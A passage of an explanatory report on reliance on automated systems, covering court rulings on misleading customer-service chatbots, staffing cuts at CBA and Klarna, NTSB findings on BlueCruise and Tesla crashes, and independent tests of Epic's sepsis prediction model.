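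The researchers who built Tessa had tested a version that could give only prewritten answers. Cass, the company that ran it, later added a feature that used generative AI to write new ones. NEDA says Cass never told it about the change, while Cass says the contract covered it. Either way, the researchers had not tested the version Maxwell used.

### Companies that counted on needing fewer staff

A company may also decide how many people to employ based on what it thinks its chatbot can do. If it overestimates the chatbot, customers wait longer and fewer staff remain to correct the chatbot's mistakes.

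In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports the bank's claim that its AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, saying that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

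The union had an interest in the outcome, but the bank later conceded much of the union's case. On 21 August the bank said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). It let the affected staff keep their jobs, move to other posts or leave voluntarily. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) cites a newspaper report that the bank also conceded that workloads had increased.

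The bank's own figure looks too small to justify the cut. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 for each of 45 full-time employees, or nine a working day. In a shift of seven and a half hours, each call would have had to take 50 minutes for the reduction to make all 45 jobs unnecessary. The bank may have counted other savings, and the bot may have sorted calls quite well. But the bank was wrong to conclude from a working bot that it needed 45 fewer people, and someone could have checked that conclusion by comparing staff workloads before and after the launch.

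Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its AI assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 agents. According to Gizmodo's *Klarna hiring back human help after going all in on AI*, the company froze hiring, and its total workforce fell from 3,800 to 2,000. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, attributed the fall to "natural attrition" rather than layoffs.

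In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes him as saying cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality". He also wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person. Mousicos (2025) reports in *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* that Siemiatkowski saw this as a change of priorities, not a retreat from AI.

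Later figures support him on that point. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, and by early 2026 Klarna said that it was doing the work of more than 850 agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Of these cases, this is the best evidence that a chatbot can work on a large scale. A company would be unlikely to keep expanding a system that failed at most of its tasks, and easy questions probably make up much of the traffic. But the figures are Klarna's own and they measure volume. Even if they and the claim about 700 agents are accurate, they don't show how often the assistant was wrong. If 1% of the first month's conversations had contained a wrong statement about a payment or a fee, that would have been 23,000 conversations.

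*As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) cites an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return. The survey measured financial returns rather than accuracy, but it suggests that the two companies were not unusual in expecting too much from AI.

### What courts and regulators have decided since

The Aesthetify case produced a more detailed ruling than Moffatt. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the chatbot's answers were the clinic's own commercial conduct. The clinic had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no person had chosen its individual answers. The judges replied that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot, since it had easily got it reprogrammed once the association complained. They added that patients were bound to ask about specialist titles, so the clinic should have made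 sure before launch that the chatbot would answer correctly.

The clinic also argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes and checks its answers. The court rejected this, finding that many consumers particularly trust a computer's reply because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. It added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it had expected customers to distrust it. The association did not have to show that any patient had lost money, because it sued under a law against misleading advertising. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final in June 2026, with an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice permitted, so it may not stand. Enyo Law's *German Regional Court holds that Google is liable* (2026) explains that another German court has held Google responsible for statements in its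 AI search summaries, though that too was a first-instance decision.

A Chinese court reached the opposite result on different facts. A man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. The chatbot insisted that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued the provider for 9,999 yuan. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim because the promise did not express the company's intention and Liang could not reasonably rely on it. The court also found that the company had displayed clear warnings and used the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy, and that Liang had shown no actual loss.

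The chatbots' different purposes help reconcile the two results. The Hangzhou defendant ran a chatbot that takes questions on every subject, and nobody can check all its answers in advance. Air Canada and Aesthetify had put chatbots on their websites to answer questions about their own businesses, so they knew the correct answers and could predict most of the questions. The Hangzhou court also said it would expect more of services in fields such as healthcare.

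Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has taken a position close to the German one. According to its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business is responsible for what its AI agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company supplied the agent. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable US decision as of June 2026.

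Some writers want the law to go further than it did in Moffatt. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, and *The Bot Gave Away the Store* bases a similar argument on apparent authority. That doctrine binds a business to a representative's promise if the business led the customer to reasonably believe that the representative was authorised to make it. The choice of doctrine matters most when a company has been careful. If the company tested its chatbot well and the chatbot still promised a refund, a negligence claim might fail, but the customer could still hold the company to the promise under apparent authority.

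### Which remedies would have helped?

Disclaimers are the cheapest remedy, but these cases give little reason to rely on them. MyCity's warning applied equally to every answer, so it could not help shopkeepers tell which were wrong. It also made the chatbot less useful, since a shopkeeper who must check every answer on the official site could start there. Warnings helped the defendant in Hangzhou, but the Hamm court refused to assume that customers doubt what a company's chatbot tells them.

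A link to the source text is more useful, but only if the customer opens it. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct policy, but Moffatt still relied on the reply, which was clear and complete enough that he had no reason to look further. The company could instead show the relevant policy sentence in the chat. Customers would then see any contradiction without clicking, though someone would still have to keep the sentence up to date.

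Fixed answers are safer for terms that bind the company, such as prices, deadlines and refund conditions. The software recognises the topic and shows text that a responsible employee has approved, so the model does not write that part of the reply. Aesthetify partly adopted this approach after the complaint. It instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that removed the word from replies. The court accepted that this had stopped the false titles. But a word filter catches only the words its designers thought of, so a reply that called the directors "leading experts in plastic surgery" would pass through.

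Fixed answers can also be wrong. Months before Maxwell's test, Tessa had told another eating disorders specialist to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass says this advice was part of the prewritten script, which the original researchers deny. However, an expert can read all of a fixed script before launch, and a correction applies to every later conversation.

Limits on what a chatbot may promise work best when the software enforces them, because the model may not follow an instruction such as "never offer a price". A chatbot without access to the system that issues offers cannot issue one, though it can still write a sentence that a customer takes for an offer. The Toronto dealer now leaves such transactions to people, according to Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026). New York appears to have narrowed the range of questions MyCity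 would answer, which reduces errors but makes the service less useful.

Handing the conversation to an employee is the only one of these remedies that involves a person before the customer gets an answer. Klarna promises that customers can always reach a person, but a customer who has just received a confident false answer has no reason to ask for one, so the topic should trigger the handover. Suppose a company receives 10,000 chats a month, 8% of them concern binding terms that no fixed answer covers, and each takes an employee six minutes. That adds up to 80 hours of work a month, or about half of one full-time job. The cost is modest, but the company has to keep the employee, and the Commonwealth Bank's experience suggests that managers may cut such posts before they know how much work remains.

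All these measures need testing before launch and after every change. According to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the British guidance calls for tests across different scenarios and regular checks for hallucinated results. The Markup twice asked MyCity a reader's question about withholding rent, in identical words, and both answers differed sharply from the one the reader had received, possibly because the city was changing the system at the time. A company can ask its chatbot each important question many times and in several wordings, much as the benchmark τ-bench does with simulated customers, and compare every reply with the company's actual policy.

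## Why do drivers trust driver assistance beyond its limits?

Carmakers now sell systems that work well enough that people stop watching, yet still rely on them to catch the remaining failures. A driver supervising the software has to notice a mistake while the car is making it, and at 70 mph the car covers about 100 feet every second. A company using a chatbot has more time, because it can hold back an answer until an employee has read it.

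### What Level 2 leaves to the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the car controls either its steering or its speed. At Level 2, or partial driving automation, it controls both, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A Level 3 system also watches the road in certain conditions, and prompts the driver to take over when necessary. A Level 4 system needs no driver within the conditions it was designed for, called its operational design domain, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. Ford's BlueCruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), known as FSD, are all Level 2 systems.

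Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 removes most of the driver's physical work, but the driver remains just as responsible. The driver now has to supervise a system that, by SAE's definition, cannot recognise or respond to some events.

The carmaker is the integrator. Ford combined radar, cameras, another company's maps and a camera that watches the driver into one product, then chose on which roads and at what speeds it would work. Tesla is also a provider, because it develops its own driving software. Both designs rely on an ordinary person being able to supervise a system that rarely needs help and still react within seconds when it does.

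### The San Antonio crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents and recommends safety measures, but cannot impose them. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise engaged hit stationary vehicles at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid them.

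On 24 February a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. In San Antonio the Ford hit a Honda CR-V that was stopped in his lane, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, and the limit was 70. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds. Moments earlier, another driver had changed lanes in time to avoid it.

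A camera on the Ford's steering column tracked the driver's eyes. In the last five seconds before the impact, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and back at the road after each, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. BlueCruise alerts the driver only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second look at the road normally restarts the count. The system therefore classed him as attentive until the impact, although he had spent four of the last five seconds looking at the screen.

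He had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, expects a warning when a driver looks away from the road for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count restarts only after the driver has watched the road for 2 seconds, so his brief looks up would not have restarted it. Another alert might not have saved the Honda's driver, though, since the one 8 seconds before impact did not.

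The car's failure to brake was partly a design choice. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for nothing endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that can operate at higher speeds, but only if the camera and radar data together give high confidence that the obstacle is a hazard. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed.

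BlueCruise nevertheless allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, including at night. Ford's software restricts the hands-free mode to highways Ford has mapped, which the NTSB considered a good safeguard. But it still allowed hands-free driving at high speed in the dark, when only the driver could be expected to prevent a crash with stationary traffic. Ford tells drivers in the owner's manual to keep their eyes on the road, but does not specifically warn them that above 65 mph the cruise control will not slow for stationary vehicles.

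The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the Ford driver's distraction, which it attributed to overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed the Honda's position and the Ford's failure to detect it as contributing factors. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times the level at which Texas presumes that a driver is drunk, and investigators could not determine why he had stopped.

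### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 am, a 23-year-old woman drove another Mach-E into two stopped cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. One had broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help. Both men died. The Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimated the woman's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and tests also found the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis.

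The car's monitoring system recorded her as looking at the road for all of the last five seconds. A still image from two seconds before the impact showed her holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a Mach-E and told him to look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. Its camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot detect a phone between the driver's eyes and the road.

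Ford also offers a feature that adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it or set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. The NTSB inferred that the feature was off, because the car was going 27 mph over the limit. At the feature's maximum setting, the car could have travelled at 65 mph in the 45 mph zone.

The speed left less time to react. Without other traffic in the way, the stopped cars would have been visible from at least 524 feet, which gives a driver five seconds to react at 71 mph and almost eight at 45 mph. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around them and may have hidden them until late. The Ford's sensors registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking requires 5.

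It is hard to judge how much BlueCruise contributed, because a drunk driver at 72 mph in a work zone might have crashed in any car. The NTSB blamed both the driver's impairment and her distraction, which it again attributed to overreliance. The phone test is stronger evidence against the design, because a sober driver could also have read messages in the same position without getting an alert.

The NTSB recommended that Ford make its new cars warn drivers who repeatedly glance away, and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone. It also recommended keeping emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and limiting speeding more tightly. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, to require better driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. In 2020, it had already asked NHTSA to develop standards for such monitoring.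 The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

Better automatic braking would help even when the driver is not watching. From September 2029, most new US cars must be able to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, in daylight and darkness. At the San Antonio car's speed, the rule only requires them to start braking. Even so, the NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In one study the NTSB cites, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury in such a collision is under 1%, compared with 76% at 74 mph.

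### Why experience makes drivers watch less

The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. The NTSB concluded that he understood BlueCruise and its limitations, so explaining the system better would probably not have changed much. His experience may have been part of the problem, because drivers learn from uneventful trips that they can look away.

Suppose a Level 2 system misses a dangerous obstacle once every 50,000 miles, at random. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with it has about a 79% chance (e^−0.24) of seeing no such failure in a year, so the system looks dependable to them. But a million such drivers would experience about 240,000 failures a year, and each failure would need an attentive driver to respond.

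Rare hazards are also harder to see. The NTSB describes laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. People could reliably spot a hazard in less than half a second when half the clips contained one, but they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% of the clips did. The San Antonio driver's last look at the road lasted 0.2 seconds, on a quiet highway where he had little reason to expect a stopped car. The studies test perception rather than supervision of a car, but they help explain why a driver who only glances at the road can miss a hazard.

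The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, surveyed owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. In the survey, which the NTSB cites, owners said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and believed that this was safer than doing them while driving manually. Studies of drivers on real roads found that they use phones and other devices more, and look away for longer, when using these systems than when driving manually. In a study of a system that required hands on the wheel, drivers received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

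Drivers can also satisfy a monitoring system without supervising the car much. A Tesla driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016. The car measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and detected that force for a total of 25 seconds. Cameras that track the eyes are an improvement, but the BlueCruise crashes show that a driver can look in the right direction, or look there often enough to satisfy the system, without paying attention.

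Some engineers have tried giving the driver more to do. According to research that the NTSB cites, systems that let the driver share the steering centre the car less precisely in its lane but keep the driver more engaged. A carmaker that makes the automated steering more precise may therefore make drivers less attentive. Shared steering works only if drivers keep their hands on the wheel, so it conflicts with the hands-free driving that Ford sells as BlueCruise.

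### Dividing the blame in Benavides v. Tesla

The NTSB investigates the causes of crashes but leaves liability to the courts. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and seriously injured her companion, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla in federal court in Miami.

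The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla said that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to help if he made a mistake.

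In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, for a total of about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the award could still change.

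The jury found McGee mostly at fault but still held Tesla partly liable, so warning drivers to pay attention did not fully protect the company. That makes sense if Tesla could foresee that some drivers would stop watching. The verdict does not establish that Autopilot would have stopped the car if McGee had kept his foot off the accelerator.

In June 2026 a Tesla in Texas crashed into a house and killed a woman inside. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that federal investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Early reports that a driver was using assistance are therefore weak evidence that the assistance caused the crash.

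### What a system's name leads drivers to expect

Even drivers who have never read the manual know the system's name, which can suggest that it does more than it can. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, ruled that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading and broke state law. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) also quotes Tesla's advertising claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Cars with these features could not drive themselves when Tesla made the claim, and the DMV found that they still could not.

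An administrative law judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted the judge's findings but put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing by 17 February and so avoided the suspension. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

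The DMV decided that the names were misleading, not that they had caused particular crashes. Experiments provide some evidence about the names' effect on beliefs. In a 2019 IIHS study, Eric Teoh asked more than 2,000 drivers about Level 2 systems, telling them only the systems' names. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of four other names. But Autopilot was already famous, so people may have been responding to what they had heard about Tesla rather than to the word.

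The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, invented two names for the same driver assistance system. Of the participants who learned about "AutonoDrive", 42% said the name made it sound as if the car could drive itself, compared with 17% for "DriveAssist". The researchers also gave the AutonoDrive group a more positive description of the system, so the name may not explain all the differences in what participants believed.

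Names are only part of the explanation. In the IIHS survey of owners, the share who were comfortable treating their car as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. The share was highest among owners of cars with General Motors' Super Cruise, not Autopilot. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving and its advertising showed people driving that way, which may have influenced owners more than the name did. The BlueCruise drivers also relied too much on their system, though its name does not promise self-driving.

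### Failure to detect poor visibility

A driver is more likely to take over in time if the car warns them that its system is performing poorly. Tesla's FSD relies only on cameras, and glare, fog or dust can obscure their view. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

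The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

That month NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis focuses on whether FSD can detect the problem and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026). It covers 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million at the earlier stage (Reuters, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*).

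The analysis was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene. It also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it thought relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of relying on cameras. The title alone proves little, and NHTSA had not concluded that FSD was defective.

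If the agency's concerns are right, telling drivers to pay attention is not enough. People driving manually usually slow down in fog because they know they cannot see well. If FSD keeps the same speed in fog and gives no alert, a driver may reasonably assume that its cameras still have a clear view of the road, and is then likely to trust the system just when they most need to be ready to intervene.

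In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into driving that broke traffic laws. Reuters reports that it covers 2.88 million Teslas with FSD, more than 50 reports of violations and a series of crashes. Supervising is especially difficult when a car makes a mistake without warning, such as moving off at a red light, because the driver has to realise that the car is not about to correct itself and then stop it.

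### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

The NTSB cites research showing that collision warnings and automatic emergency braking reduce crashes and make them less severe. These features warn the driver or brake when the driver misses a hazard. A Level 2 system instead takes over the routine driving and relies on the driver to notice anything it fails to handle.

Evidence that Level 2 adds to this benefit is weak. In a 2024 study, the IIHS compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features. After allowing for factors such as headlight quality, it found no reduction in crash rates and concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems. The study also did not show that Level 2 makes driving more dangerous overall.

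For the second quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.69 million miles driven with Autopilot in use and one per 963,000 miles driven without it. It compared both with a US average of one per 702,000 miles. Taken at face value, these figures mean Autopilot made a Tesla about seven times safer.

The main objection is that people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. In an invented example, cars crash once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles on other roads, whether or not the software is on. If 90% of the miles with the software on are on highways, but only 30% of the miles with it off are, cars will crash once every 3.1 million miles with it on and once every 1.3 million miles with it off. The software will appear to make driving more than twice as safe, even though it has no effect.

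The comparison with the US average has further problems. Teslas are newer than the average car and have more safety features. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, while the national figure also includes less severe crashes that people reported to the police. Drivers may also switch Autopilot off when conditions become difficult, so the riskier miles count as manual driving. Tesla's cars may still be safer with Autopilot on, but these figures cannot establish by how much.

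Official crash reports don't solve the problem. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. These include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. The NTSB found that Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports by December 2025, about 85% of the total, while nine other carmakers had submitted fewer than ten each.

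Teslas' true share of such crashes may be lower than 85%, because carmakers differ in how much crash data they collect. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and it learned of 83% of its reported crashes that way. Ford's system did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators called. A carmaker that collects less information can therefore appear to have a safer product. NHTSA found that Tesla, too, may have under-reported crashes in poor visibility because of problems with its data and labelling.

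The public sees even less crash data than the regulator does. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three filings on fatal crashes in which a Tesla system was reportedly on, and notes that redactions limit what outsiders can learn from the federal records. Without the redacted details, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether the system caused a crash or merely happened to be on.

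Crash counts also need to be compared with the distance driven. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that carmakers report how many miles their cars travel with automation on, but NHTSA did not require it. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. NHTSA could use those figures to calculate crash rates for FSD and manual driving. But it did not ask Tesla to break down the mileage by type of road, so the comparison could make FSD look safer simply because of where people use it.

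## What happens when hospitals rely on a tool's reported accuracy?

Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so they can find out how well an automated system works more easily than drivers can, but many never check. Wong, Currey and colleagues note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients. These health systems rely instead on the developer's accuracy figure, which comes from other patients and may use a different definition of success.

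### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment improves the chance of survival, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and that hundreds of hospitals used it. The model updates this score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

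Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would produce an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model, covering about 38,500 stays at their own hospital system in 2018 and 2019. Of these stays, 2,552 involved sepsis. The model had an AUC of 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's chosen threshold, it missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it flagged 18% of all stays.

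The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was 33%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis it left unflagged, was 83%. In 1,000 such stays, about 66 patients would have sepsis, and the model would flag 22 of them. It would also flag about 159 of the other 934, so only 12% of its alerts would be correct. Even a correct alert added little if doctors were already treating the patient. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 flagged stays.

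Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that Michigan's threshold was low. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. Raising the threshold could not have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

The two sides had also counted sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) later tested a newer version of the model on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. With the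 same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, so the score could rise because the doctor had already recognised the danger. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients that measured this effect. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers included predictions from the whole stay. This fell to 62% when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, close to chance, when they used only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The 53% figure is the relevant one for a hospital that bought the model for early warning, and relying on the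 87% figure would have misled it.

### Why results differ between hospitals

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The model therefore matched Epic's figure in some tests but not others. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Very sick patients often have abnormal test results whether or not they have sepsis, which makes it harder to tell which of them have it. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within hospitals when they tested the newer version. Its AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

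Epic released that second version in 2022, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had all done so. It outperformed the first version at every site, and at three of the four its AUC was within or above Epic's reported range of 0.83 to 0.86. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

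The sites still differed in ways that matter to staff. The researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
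| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet four out of five of its alerts were false. Fewer than 2% of the patients analysed there developed sepsis. Among 1,000 such patients, the model would catch about 11 of the 18 with sepsis and wrongly flag about 39 of the others.

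The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before they had one. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases rather than 60%. Doctors may have recognised many of the excluded patients without help, because they were ill enough to meet the criteria for sepsis within an hour.

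Hospitals have been slow to replace the older model. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

### The case for an imperfect alert

Hospitals that use these tools object that patients also die while hospitals wait for a better one. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. On this view, a tool should be compared with the care patients would otherwise get. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, made that comparison in Siwicki's interview, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. She said that, by Epic's own figures, the first version of Epic's tool had found about 10% more patients with sepsis than SIRS, a common checklist of symptoms, while flagging 27% fewer patients.

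Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial of 598 patients at MetroHealth's emergency department in Cleveland in 2019, reported in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). For one group, staff saw the sepsis warning and a pharmacist was notified, while the other group had standard care. The first group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent more time alive and out of hospital over 28 days (24.1 days against 22.5). Overall antibiotic use did not increase. Tarabichi argued in a MetroHealth statement that other studies had judged the score "in isolation", which is not how hospitals use it.

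This is a good reason to think that a tool with a low AUC can still be useful, since an alert that catches only some cases can help if staff keep looking for the others. But the trial tested the warning together with the pharmacist's involvement, so it doesn't show what the warning would achieve alone. It was a small trial in one emergency department. Barey said that it ended early because it was going well, and trials that stop early for that reason tend to exaggerate benefits. Another hospital reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after introducing the alert. Dutta and colleagues consider that result prone to bias, partly because staff who are looking harder for sepsis also find milder cases.

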